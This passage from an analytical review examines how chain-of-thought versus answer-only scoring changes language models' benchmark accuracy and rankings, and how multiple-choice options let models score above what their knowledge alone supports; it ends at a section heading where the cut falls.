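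On GPQA, the gap shows no steady trend with model size. The smallest model scores close to the 25% guessing floor in both modes, so its 5-point gap is weak evidence about its reasoning. The gap is largest for the 8B model, mainly because it scored surprisingly low with thinking off, below even the 4B model. Wang and colleagues got a higher score from the 8B model, which suggests that the Qwen Team's prompt led it to write fewer steps or less readable answers, but this can't be confirmed from the report.

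Comparisons within this family also can't isolate the effect of size on the gap, because they compare the two largest fully trained models with smaller ones trained by distillation.

### Learning from a reasoning model

Distillation improves written reasoning. The Qwen Team started with an 8B model that had already learned from a larger model's replies and compared two ways of training it further. Reinforcement learning raised its chain-of-thought score on GPQA from 55.6% to 61.3%. Further distillation, in which the model wrote its own replies and learned to match the larger model's token probabilities, raised the score from 55.6% to 63.3% with about a tenth of the computing time. The team doesn't report scores with thinking off for these versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap changed.

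A distilled model can also have a large gap because its immediate answers are poor. R1-Llama-8B is a Llama model trained on the replies of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model. In the MMLU tests by Jo and colleagues, it scored just 53.0% answer-only and gained 15.8 points with chain of thought. The Llama model of the same size in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* gained only 2.5 points, but it scored higher in both settings, with 68.8% answer-only and 71.3% with chain of thought. The prompts and extraction methods differed, so the exact figures aren't comparable. Still, the 16-point difference in answer-only scores suggests that training only on long reasoning can make a model worse at answering without it. Qwen's distillation, unlike R1-Llama-8B's, includes examples of both modes.

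### Familiarity with the exam format

A model may also do better in one setting because its training included similar questions and answers. There is good evidence that training affects how well a model handles the format. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that LLaMA-65B scored 68.9% on five-shot MMLU after a small amount of instruction training. Hugging Face later measured 63.6% for the model without that training, using the original MMLU code. Such a small amount of training is unlikely to have added much knowledge, so practice in answering questions probably accounts for part of the difference.

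In the CMMLU study, adding one solved example to the prompt raised the scores of base models overall and lowered those of models trained to follow instructions. Li and colleagues suggest that base models needed the example to understand the task, and that its layout didn't match what the other models had seen in training. They did not test this explanation.

It is harder to show that familiarity changes the gap, because developers seldom publish enough of their training data for anyone to check. Lambert describes how developers now write prompts for particular exams, or even for particular categories of question, to get reasoning followed by an answer in a set format. A developer that also trains on such prompts would raise its chain-of-thought scores more than its answer-only scores. Lyu's finding that trained models put more of their answers in a box fits this.

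Familiarity with the questions themselves should instead narrow the gap, because a model that remembers an answer doesn't need to work it out. Two Korean exams from Hong and colleagues allow a rough test. KMMLU-Redux consists of technical qualification questions taken from websites, while KMMLU-Pro uses official papers from the most recent year, which are less likely to have been in the models' training data. If memory were narrowing the gap, reasoning should add less on KMMLU-Redux. Across the four larger Qwen3 models, EXAONE 4.0 32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it added an average of 5.7 points on KMMLU-Redux and 5.8 on KMMLU-Pro. The test is weak because the exams cover different subjects and the researchers had already removed questions from KMMLU-Redux that they found in a large collection of web text.

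## How the two settings come to rank models differently

In published tables that report scores for the same models on the same questions in both settings, the share of model pairs that swap places ranges from zero to more than a fifth. Some swaps are clear, and others are small enough to be due to chance.

### The condition for a reversal

Suppose model A leads model B by d points in the answer-only setting, and their gaps are g_A and g_B. With chain of thought:

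A's lead = d − (g_B − g_A)

The order reverses if g_B − g_A is larger than d.

In tests by Sprague and colleagues, two models switched places on MMLU-Pro when chain of thought was used. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 47.2% answer-only and 58.5% with chain of thought, while GPT-4o mini scored 42.6% and 62.3%. GPT-4o mini gained 19.7 points and Gemini gained 11.3, so GPT-4o mini went from 4.6 points behind to 3.8 points ahead.

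The gain from chain of thought can vary even more among newer models. *WearableQA* (2026), a ten-option exam on data from wearable health devices, found that chain of thought raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by up to 27 points on questions about a single signal, but raised that of open-weight models by only 2.3 points on average. Where Claude gained 27 points, an open-weight model with the average gain could score 24 points higher than Claude under answer-only scoring and still score lower with chain of thought. The difference was smaller on questions that combine several signals, where Claude gained up to 14 points and the open-weight models gained 3.0 on average.

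Two models keep their order under chain-of-thought scoring if the one already ahead gains more from it. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o gained 17.1 points and Llama 2 7B gained 0.3, which widened GPT-4o's lead from 35.4 points to 52.2. When Ariel and colleagues switched from requested to forced answers, the model with the larger gain changed in about one pair in five, but this is a reversal of gains, not of scores.

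### Exams that cover several subjects

An exam score is a weighted average of subject scores. Let w_s be the weight of subject s, with all the weights adding up to 1, and let d_s, g_A,s and g_B,s be the answer-only lead and the two gaps in that subject. Then:

A's chain-of-thought lead = Σ w_s · [d_s − (g_B,s − g_A,s)]

The order can therefore depend on how much each subject counts. Take two invented models:

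| Model | Mathematics, answer only | Mathematics, chain of thought | Other subjects, answer only | Other subjects, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 55 | 80 | 81 |
| B | 38 | 70 | 75 | 76 |

With chain of thought, B leads by 15 points in mathematics and A leads by 5 in everything else. If mathematics makes up a share m of the exam, A's overall lead is 5(1 − m) − 15m, or 5 − 20m. The models tie when m is 25%.

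| Share of mathematics | A, answer only | B, answer only | A, chain of thought | B, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72.0 | 67.6 | 75.8 | 74.8 |
| 40% | 64.0 | 60.2 | 70.6 | 73.6 |

Model A scores higher on both exams in the answer-only setting, but only on the first with chain of thought. The subject scores are the same in both rows. MMLU-Pro changed the mix of subjects in a similar way, raising the combined share of mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering from 15% in MMLU to 39%. Two models could therefore rank differently on MMLU and MMLU-Pro even if an evaluator used chain of thought for both.

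The evaluator also chooses how to average scores. C-Eval gives each of its 52 subjects the same weight, although college economics has 557 questions and middle-school geography has 125.

### C-Eval in both settings

Huang and colleagues divided C-Eval's subjects into four levels: middle school (7 subjects), high school (8), college (25) and professional (12). Twenty are in STEM, ten are in the social sciences and 11 are in the humanities. The other 11 include medicine, accountancy and the civil service exam. Most questions came from PDF and Word files, which the researchers considered less likely than ordinary web text to be in a model's training data.

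Besides its five worked examples, each subject has a small validation set and a larger test set. The test sets contain 12,342 questions in total. Their answers are secret, so developers must submit their models' choices to a website to get a score. Eight of the mathematics, physics and chemistry subjects also form a harder exam called C-Eval Hard.

They tested nine models in both settings, with five solved examples in each prompt:

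| Model | Answer only | Chain of thought | Gap | Rank, answer only | Rank, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.7 | 68.3 | −0.4 | 1 | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 54.4 | 50.0 | −4.4 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude-v1.3 | 54.2 | 54.2 | 0.0 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude-instant-v1.0 | 45.9 | 44.5 | −1.4 | 4 | 4 |
| GLM-130B | 40.3 | 28.8 | −11.5 | 5 | 8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 38.8 | 30.3 | −8.5 | 6 | 7 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 34.5 | 34.5 | 0.0 | 7 | 5 |
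| Chinese-LLaMA-13B | 33.3 | 25.4 | −7.9 | 8 | 9 |
| MOSS | 31.1 | 31.2 | +0.1 | 9 | 6 |

Seven of the 36 pairs among the nine models change order between answer-only and chain-of-thought scoring. ChatGPT and Claude-v1.3 swap places. With chain of thought, GLM-130B falls behind LLaMA-65B, ChatGLM-6B and MOSS, LLaMA-65B falls behind ChatGLM-6B and MOSS, and Chinese-LLaMA-13B falls behind MOSS. Chain of thought hardly helped any of the models that moved up. MOSS gained only 0.1 points but rose from last to sixth because three models ahead of it lost between 8 and 12 points.

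Huang and colleagues suggest that GLM-130B and LLaMA-65B lost so much accuracy because their training didn't include worked reasoning. The prompts may also have contributed, since some may have contained fewer examples in the chain-of-thought setting. Examples with worked reasoning are longer than those with only an answer letter, and the researchers used fewer than five when five didn't fit in a model's context window.

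The researchers left two more models, Bloomz-mt and Chinese-Alpaca-13B, out of the chain-of-thought results because they failed to produce valid reasoning for many questions. Leaving them out probably makes the two rankings look more alike. Bloomz-mt had scored 39.0% in the answer-only setting, just above LLaMA-65B. If it had been included and had ranked last with chain of thought, it would have added four reversals.

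The averages also hide large changes in individual subjects. GPT-4's overall score barely moved, but these four subjects changed by 8 to 10 points:

| Subject | GPT-4, answer only | GPT-4, chain of thought | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| College physics | 50.6 | 60.2 | +9.6 |
| Probability and statistics | 53.6 | 62.0 | +8.4 |
| High-school physics | 69.1 | 61.1 | −8.0 |
| Middle-school chemistry | 81.1 | 71.4 | −9.7 |

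Chain of thought helped with physics at one level and hurt at another, so the need for calculation doesn't explain the pattern by itself. The college physics scores correspond to 89 and 106 right answers out of 176, a difference of 17 questions. With 52 subjects, one or two changes this large could easily be luck.

Huang and colleagues also cite ChatGLM-6B's rise from 20.2% to 41.0% in middle-school physics as an encouraging result, but the 20.2% is below the 25% expected from guessing. In the same table, the model's answer-only scores in three mathematics subjects are only 3.4% to 4.2%, probably because the scoring program missed most of its answers in those subjects. Its answer-only scores in the 20 science and technology subjects average 23.2% in this table but 30.4% in the main results, so the two tables may come from different runs. These problems make the two of the seven reversals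 that involve ChatGLM-6B less certain.

On C-Eval Hard, eight of the 36 pairs reverse. Seven of these pairs are among the five weakest models, which scored between 15.4% and 26.1% with chain of thought. Since guessing would give 25%, their order is very weak evidence of their ability in mathematics or physics. The eighth pair is again ChatGPT and Claude-v1.3. ChatGPT led 41.4% to 39.0% with answers only and trailed 35.0% to 39.2% with chain of thought.

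### Measuring agreement with Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau expresses the agreement between two rankings as a single number. If C pairs have the same order in both rankings and D pairs are reversed:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite rankings, and 0 for rankings that agree on half the pairs. *Signal and Noise* (2025) shows that tau equals twice the share of agreeing pairs, minus 1, so 80% agreement gives 0.6. The two rankings have a tau of (29 − 7)/36 = 0.61 on C-Eval and 0.56 on C-Eval Hard. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) recommends Kendall's tau over other rank correlations for this purpose because it compares the order of pairs directly.

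Tied scores need a small correction. *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025) uses a version called tau-b:

τ_b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T₁)(C + D + T₂)]

T₁ is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and T₂ is the number tied only in the second. The 14 models that Sprague and colleagues tested make 91 pairs. On MMLU-Pro, 83 pairs keep their order, seven reverse, and one is tied in the answer-only setting, where GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B both scored 55.0%. This gives:

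τ_b = (83 − 7) / √(91 × 90) = 0.84

The same calculation for two of their other exams shows how reversals depend on the spread of the gaps. None of these prompts included solved examples.

| Exam | Average gap | Smallest and largest gap | Reversed pairs | Tied pairs | Tau-b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.2 | +0.2 and +5.1 | 2 of 91 | 2 | 0.94 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10.3 | +0.3 and +19.7 | 7 of 91 | 1 | 0.84 |
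| BIG-Bench Hard | 15.3 | −2.1 and +28.0 | 17 of 91 | 0 | 0.63 |

On MMLU, the gaps between each model's two scores are all within 5 points of each other, so only models with similar scores can swap places. On BIG-Bench Hard, the gaps are spread over 30 points. GPT-4o mini has the largest gap on both MMLU-Pro, where it climbs from ninth to sixth, and BIG-Bench Hard, where it climbs from ninth to fourth.

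Whether two models swap ranks can depend on whether the prompt includes solved examples. Without examples, GPT-4o mini led Gemini 1.5 Flash on MMLU by 0.1 percentage points in the answer-only setting, and it stayed ahead with chain of thought. With five examples, Gemini led by 79.0% to 77.8% in the answer-only setting but trailed by 78.1% to 82.3% with chain of thought. This was the only reversal among the ten models that Sprague and colleagues tested on MMLU with examples.

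### Which reversals are larger than the noise

A different set of questions of the same kind would produce slightly different scores. If models A and B have accuracies p_A and p_B on n questions, the standard error of the difference between them is roughly:

SE = √{[p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / n}

MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions. For Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini in the answer-only setting, the formula gives a standard error of √[(0.249 + 0.245)/12,000], or 0.64 percentage points. If two models were equally good, a lead of more than 1.96 standard errors, here about 1.3 points, would appear less than 5% of the time. A reversal is convincing only if the first model's answer-only lead and the second model's chain-of-thought lead both exceed this threshold.

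| First model | Second model | First model's lead, answer only | Second model's lead, chain of thought | Both above 1.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | 4.6 | 3.8 | yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Qwen 2 72B | 2.9 | 4.3 | yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | 2.4 | 6.8 | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2 7B | 1.8 | 0.2 | no |
| Phi-3 Small | GPT-4o mini | 1.1 | 7.5 | no |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.2 | 8.1 | no |
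| Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o mini | 0.1 | 14.2 | no |

Three of the seven pass, but the setting clearly matters for some of the others too. For example, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini were level in the answer-only setting but 14.2 points apart with chain of thought.

This formula treats the two models as if they had answered different questions. Because they sat the same exam, an evaluator can do better with a paired comparison, which looks at each question in turn. Questions that both models got right, or both got wrong, don't affect the difference. If exactly one of the models is right on a share q of the questions, and the lead is d as a fraction, then:

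SE = √[(q − d²) / n]

Models tend to find the same questions easy, which makes q smaller and the test more sensitive. If Phi-3 Small's mistakes were unrelated to GPT-4o mini's, q would be about 49% and Phi-3 Small's 1.1-point lead would be only 1.7 standard errors. The lead would pass the threshold if q were below about 38%. Sprague and colleagues published every model's replies, so anyone can calculate q. They used a paired method to test each model's gap, but not to compare models.

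On C-Eval's 12,342 test questions, the threshold is about 1.2 points, and five of the seven reversals pass. The exceptions are ChatGPT and Claude-v1.3, which were 0.2 points apart in answer-only scoring, and LLaMA-65B and MOSS, which were 0.9 points apart in chain-of-thought scoring. GLM-130B and LLaMA-65B pass narrowly, each leading by 1.5 points in one setting. On MMLU, neither of the two reversals in the table of 14 models passes, because every lead is under 1 point.

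Another approach is to measure how much a ranking changes when only the questions change. *BenchBrowser* (2026) draws two random samples from the same exam, ranks the models on each, and calculates tau between the two rankings. This tau is a ceiling for comparisons between settings, because rankings from two different settings can hardly be expected to agree better than two rankings from the same setting.

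C-Eval's validation set allows a rough version of this test. Huang and colleagues report five-shot, answer-only scores for the same nine models on its 1,346 questions. That ranking differs from the test-set ranking only in the order of ChatGPT and Claude-v1.3, which gives a tau of 0.94, compared with 0.61 between the two settings. Because the validation set is small, chance affects this comparison more than the one between settings, yet only one pair is reversed. Chance is therefore unlikely to have caused most of the seven reversals between settings.

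Recent data is more limited. The Qwen Team's scores for its eight Qwen3 models, with thinking off and on, show no reversals on MMLU-Redux and three among 28 pairs on GPQA Diamond. In all three, the answer-only lead is at most 2.4 points, while the standard error of a difference on this 198-question exam is about 5 points. Most of these models also differ greatly in size, so their order is less likely to change between settings. Comparing models of similar strength from different developers would be a harder test of whether rankings stay the same.

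### Reordering without any written steps

Rankings also change within the answer-only setting. On C-Eval, three of the 36 model pairs switch order when the prompt contains five solved examples instead of none, which gives a tau of 0.83. In one of these pairs, the examples lowered GLM-130B's score from 44.0% to 40.3% and raised Claude-instant's from 40.6% to 45.9%.

Parupudi (2026) measured this more thoroughly in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, testing twelve open-weight models on 3,679 questions from MMLU and three other exams under 26 setups. Twenty-four setups combined six orders of the options with four prompt layouts, and took the model's choice from its reply. The other two compared the probabilities the model assigned to the text of each option, corrected for length.

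Four of the 12 models came first in at least one version. Gemma 4 31B, which led under the standard version, scored from 31% to 89% depending on the version. Mixtral 8x7B was 11th under the standard version and first under another. Its best score in any version was 66%, so it must have come first because the stronger models' scores fell sharply.

The top of the ranking was steadier than this suggests. One of two models came first in 24 of the 26 versions, and their median leads were about 182 and 99 questions. Two other models each came first once, one by a single question and the other by three, which is effectively a tie.

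Parupudi also argues that the order of neighbouring models depends almost entirely on questions whose marks change between versions. On questions that both models in a pair answered consistently in all 26 versions, five of the 11 neighbouring pairs had identical results and four differed on a single question. But few questions meet this condition, only 75 to 158 of the 3,679 for the four pairs that differed on one question. These questions are probably mostly very easy or very hard, so two models of similar strength would be expected to tie on them. Parupudi has stronger evidence that the scoring method affected results more than option order did. On average, models were right under every scoring method on 31% of the questions and under every option order on 60%.

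### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

The best-known reversal is in Google's report on its first Gemini models, *Gemini* (2023). In the five-shot, answer-only setting, GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU and Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. With 32 sampled chains of thought, Gemini Ultra scored 90.0% and GPT-4 scored 87.3%. Google emphasized the second result, which made Gemini Ultra the first model to exceed the 89.8% estimated for human experts.

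The two gaps are 6.3 points for Gemini Ultra and 0.9 for GPT-4. They differ by 5.4 points, which is twice GPT-4's initial lead of 2.7. However, Google didn't simply take a majority vote of the 32 chains. It used a method called uncertainty-routed chain of thought, which works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 chains of thought for a question, and the program counts their answers.
2. If the most common answer has a large enough share, the program accepts it.
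3. If not, the program discards the chains and uses the model's direct answer, given without any steps.

Google chose the required share separately for each model, using a validation set. An appendix compares this method with its two ingredients:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 84.0 | 84.2 | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Vote of 32 chains | 85.0 | about 87.3 | GPT-4 by about 2.3 |
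| Vote of 32 chains, or the direct answer if they disagree | 90.0 | 87.3 | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 |

With a plain vote, GPT-4 stays ahead. Gemini Ultra overtakes it only with the combined method, which raised Gemini Ultra's score by 5 points and GPT-4's by almost nothing. GPT-4's answer-only lead is also uncertain. It is 2.7 points using GPT-4's previously reported score of 86.4%, but only 0.2 points in Google's own test of direct answers, which is well within the noise for MMLU's 14,042 questions.

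For Gemini Ultra, the combined method gives the same answers as the plain vote whenever the chains agree, so its 5.0-point lead over the vote comes entirely from questions where the chains disagreed and the direct answer did better. Its 6.0-point lead over direct answers comes entirely from questions where the chains agreed and the vote did better. Each setting was much better on one part of the exam, even though their overall scores were close, at 84.0% for direct answers and 85.0% for the vote. Google's explanation is that chains may do more harm than good when a model is clearly inconsistent. The report doesn't explain why this would affect Gemini Ultra so much more than GPT-4.

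Gemini Ultra's 90.0% is a valid score for a defined procedure, but it is partly an answer-only score, so it doesn't show that the model was better than GPT-4 at chain of thought.

### Tables that mix the settings

The main table in *Gemini* also compares models across settings. Its MMLU row gives these scores, among others:

| Model | Score | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | 79.6 | five-shot |
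| Gemini Pro | 79.1 | eight chains of thought, with the same fallback |
| Claude 2 | 78.5 | five-shot, chain of thought |
| PaLM 2-L | 78.4 | five-shot |
| Grok 1 | 73.0 | five-shot |
| Gemini Pro | 71.8 | five-shot |
| GPT-3.5 | 70 | five-shot |

With eight chains, Gemini Pro is just behind Inflection-2 and 9 points ahead of GPT-3.5. With its five-shot score, it falls below PaLM 2-L and Grok 1 and leads GPT-3.5 by only about 2 points. Google labelled every score, so readers can find the like-for-like comparison, but those who look only at the top figure in each column will get a different order. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), which reports tests of both models by outside researchers, found that Gemini Pro scored slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU. It also found some loss of accuracy with chain of thought.

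Since late 2024, tables have often mixed the settings in a less visible way, by including a reasoning model in a column labelled as having no chain of thought. Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, tested six models with several prompts, using Stanford's HELM program for the scoring. Two of the prompts didn't ask for steps: HELM's usual one and a version with the same instruction in a different layout. A third asked for step-by-step reasoning. These are the two pairs that reverse on MMLU-Pro and GPQA between HELM's usual prompt and the step-by-step one:

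| Exam | Model | HELM's usual prompt | Different layout, no steps requested | Steps requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3-mini | 77.1 | 78.4 | 76.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.3 | 77.7 | 79.7 |
| GPQA | GPT-4o | 45.5 | 41.7 | 52.5 |
| GPQA | Llama 3.3 70B | 40.4 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

In the MMLU-Pro pair, the first column compares o3-mini's chain-of-thought score with Claude's answer-only score, so the apparent rank reversal is not a true reversal between the two settings. o3-mini is a reasoning model and wrote a chain of thought before its reply whatever the prompt asked for. Its score hardly changed, while Claude, which the researchers ran without its reasoning mode, gained 3.4 points. Both models reason in writing only in the last column, where Claude's 3.5-point lead on 1,000 questions is slightly too small to rule out chance.

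On GPQA, GPT-4o and Llama had already swapped places when the layout changed, before any prompt asked for steps. Llama's score rose by 15.4 points with the new layout and didn't rise further when the prompt requested reasoning. Llama may have started to write out steps unasked, or the new layout may have made its answers easier to read. In either case, an evaluator who had tried only HELM's usual prompt and the step-by-step one would have attributed the whole gain to chain of thought.

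Aali and colleagues report that rankings changed on five of their seven exams. They compared the ranking under HELM's usual prompt with the ranking under whichever prompt gave each model its best score, including prompts that a program had optimized with solved examples. Choosing the best of several results after seeing them tends to exaggerate the change. Between HELM's usual prompt and the plain step-by-step one, only one of the 15 pairs of models switches order on MMLU-Pro and one on GPQA, for a tau of 0.87 on each. All 15 pairs keep their order on HeadQA, a set of medical exam questions.

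## What the answer options give away

The right answer to a multiple-choice question is always in the prompt. A model that doesn't know the answer can guess, rule out some options, or test each one against the question. Writing out steps makes the last two easier, so the gap between answer-only and chain-of-thought scores can reflect better use of the options as well as better knowledge or calculation.

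### Blind guessing

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share p of the questions and picks at random among the k options on the rest:

accuracy = p + (1 − p)/k

The table shows what happens if writing out steps raises p from 0.5 to 0.7.

| Options | Answer only | Chain of thought | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 0.5 + 0.5/4 = 62.5% | 0.7 + 0.3/4 = 77.5% | 15 points |
| Ten | 0.5 + 0.5/10 = 55% | 0.7 + 0.3/10 = 73% | 18 points |
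| None | 50% | 70% | 20 points |

The same improvement looks smaller with fewer options because the model was already guessing more of those questions right. With k options, guessing multiplies the improvement by 1 − 1/k, which is 0.75 for four options and 0.9 for ten, so going from four to ten should widen a gap by a fifth. GPT-4o's gap on questions with an equals sign was 16 points wider on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, and the extra options explain only about 5 of those points.

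Blind guessing shrinks every model's gap by the same factor, so it can't change the order of two models on the same exam. The order can change only if some models guess better than others.

### Guesses that aren't blind

Models often guess better or worse than chance. A model that can rule out two of four options has a 50% chance of answering correctly, not 25%. Wrong options can also match the result of a particular mistake. In C-Eval's acid and alkali question, a solver who inverts the ratio will choose option D every time. If all of a model's errors were like this, a model that knew half the answers would score 50%, not the 62.5% expected from guessing the rest at random.

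A model can seem skilled just because it favors one letter. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, gave models the options from a Ukrainian exam for judges but hid the questions. Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time and scored 29.2%, apparently better than chance. A was right slightly more often than the other letters, so this habit alone would have given the model 28.7%.

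To allow for all this, let g be the model's chance of being right when it doesn't know the answer:

accuracy = p + (1 − p)g

If writing out steps changes p₁ to p₂ and g₁ to g₂, then:

gap = (p₂ − p₁)(1 − g₁) + (1 − p₂)(g₂ − g₁)

The first term comes from knowing or working out more answers, and the second from using the options better. If p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and g from 0.25 to 0.5, the gap is 15 + 7.5 = 22.5 points. If p stays at 0.5 and only g rises, there is still a gap of 12.5 points. Researchers can't separate the two terms from an exam score alone, so they have to change what the model sees.

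### Elimination, working backwards and wording

The acid and alkali question shows how options can replace part of a solution. Options C and D (1:11 and 1:9) are mostly alkali, so the pH would stay close to the alkali's 13 rather than fall to 11. Option A (11:1) has 0.11 moles of acid against 0.1 of alkali, so the mixture would be acidic. That leaves B, with no need to set up an equation. Eliminating the other options still takes several small calculations, which a model can do more easily if it can write them down.

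A model can also work out an answer and pick the nearest option. This can make up for a rounding error, but it can also leave a misunderstanding undetected. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, give the example of an MMLU-Pro question about the total change in entropy when nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Gemma 3 27B calculated only the gas's share, 2.88 J/K, and chose the closest option, 3.2 J/K.

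The correct option in that question is the only one without a unit, so a test-taker who knows no physics might pick it as the odd one out. In a biology question from the same exam, the correct option is much longer than the other nine.

Chandak and colleagues compared models' replies to the same questions with and without answer options, and every model's replies were longer on average with the options. Typically a model first solved the problem. If its answer wasn't listed, it tried again or went through the options one at a time.

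### Reasoning before or after seeing the options

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested how much this helps, using 27 models and 15 benchmarks. They presented questions in five ways:

1. The options without the question.
2. The question and its options together.
3. The question without options.
4. The question first, with the options shown only after the model had reasoned.
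5. A version in which "No other option is correct" replaced one of the options, sometimes the right one.

The models reasoned in writing in all of these formats, so the study has no ordinary answer-only score. In the fourth format, models without built-in reasoning had to give a letter as soon as they saw the options.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had no options. OpenAI's o3, whose size is not public, scored 77.3% without options, so it could gain at most 22.7 points.

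Raman and colleagues subtracted the effect of blind guessing, using the formula above:

exploitation = accuracy with options − [accuracy without options + (1 − accuracy without options)/k]

Suppose a model scores 55% without answer options and 90% with four. Guessing on the questions it would otherwise get wrong would raise its score from 55% to 66.25%, and the remaining 23.75 points count as exploiting the options. Nearly every model gained more from the options than guessing could explain, and reasoning models generally exploited them more. Picking the option nearest to their own answer explained only about 23% of the questions that reasoning models got right with options and wrong without.

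Some of the difference may come from marking. A program checked the free answers against strict rules, so it may have rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form.

When models reasoned before seeing the options, multiple choice remained a good proxy for answering freely. To get this result, Raman and colleagues had to adjust for models that reached the right answer and then chose the wrong letter, which happened in 0.8% of cases for Llama-3-8B but 67.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. They counted a question as correct if either the free answer or the choice of letter was right. All but one of the models they compared still did better than this generous score when they could reason with the options in view, even after subtracting what they could get from the options alone.

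### Answering without the question

If a model can choose correctly without seeing the question, the options must contain some useful information. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models this way, with and without reasoning, on 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam.

All 12 models scored well above chance when shown only the answer options, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and exam when models saw the full question, and in 15 when they saw only the options. Asking GPT-5 Mini for more reasoning effort made its explanations longer but hardly improved its accuracy.

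Ovcharov's results are similar. On 400 questions, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 to think step by step raised its score from 73.8% to 80.5% when it saw the question and from 34.3% to 38.8% when it saw only the answer options. Only the first increase was statistically significant. But increases of 6.7 and 4.5 points are not very different, and the experiment is too small to show that thinking step by step helps less without the question.

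Balepur and colleagues argue that a model that answers correctly without seeing the question isn't always taking a shortcut. They read 180 explanations that models gave for their choices on ARC. Some strategies were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to infer the question. Given the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum, Gemini 2.5 Pro guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees. That inference requires some of the knowledge that the exam is meant to test.

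On ARC, when models tried to infer the question, they had inferred it correctly in 83% of the cases where they chose the right answer and 9% of the cases where they chose a wrong one. Explanations that relied on shallow cues were less likely to lead to the right answer on ARC, but not on MMLU. This evidence is limited because a model's explanation may not show how it chose, and a second researcher checked only 20 of the labels. A model that infers the question is also still doing a different task from the one in the exam.

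How much the options give away depends on how they are written. After Ovcharov removed the questions that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from the options alone, GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of the remaining 8,128 right without seeing the question. The options were complete legal statements, which a model can judge without the question. The exam had been public since 2024, but tests on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also did well, found no evidence that they had memorized it. On a Swiss law exam with options such as "i and iii", which refer to statements in the question, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% from the options alone, slightly below chance.

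Adding more options doesn't necessarily stop models from finding the right answer without the question. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options alone. It reached 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is about 10%. They suspect that the wrong options GPT-4-Turbo wrote for MMLU-Pro make the right answer easier to spot. Without this training, the model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro. The trained score therefore shows how much a model could learn to exploit the options, and ordinary models may exploit them less.

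### Removing the options

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as an alternative to multiple choice. The model receives only the question and writes its own answer, and a second language model then checks whether that answer means the same as the correct option.

They tested this on difficult MATH problems, where a program can reliably check free answers. They measured agreement with the program on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

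| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.97 |
| Judging each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Comparing the probabilities of the options' wording | 0.07 |

Most disagreements for ordinary multiple choice were questions the model got right with options but couldn't answer without them. Judging the options separately gave almost the same overall accuracy as answer matching (about 50% and 52%), but the two methods often marked different questions as correct. The last method hides the options from the model but doesn't let it write any steps, which may be why it did so badly on mathematics.

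Several of 17 models changed rank significantly when they had to answer MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond questions without the options. The comparison used only questions that make sense without them. On MMLU-Pro, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably, while smaller commercial models such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to rise. On GPQA Diamond, scores dropped by more than 20 points, and the best models got 60%. Guessing on the other 40% would add 10 points, so guessing explains at most about half of the drop.

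These rankings cover only the questions that two researchers kept, which were 126 of the 198 in GPQA Diamond and 493 of 800 sampled from MMLU-Pro. The selection favours science and mathematics, where questions more often have a single answer that doesn't depend on the options.

Removing the answer options doesn't always change how models rank. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports identical rankings with and without options on 850 paired items about the news. The drop in scores also varies. In a small test of five models, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that MMLU scores were 9.2 points higher with options, a much smaller difference than in the other two studies.

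### How the options affect each setting

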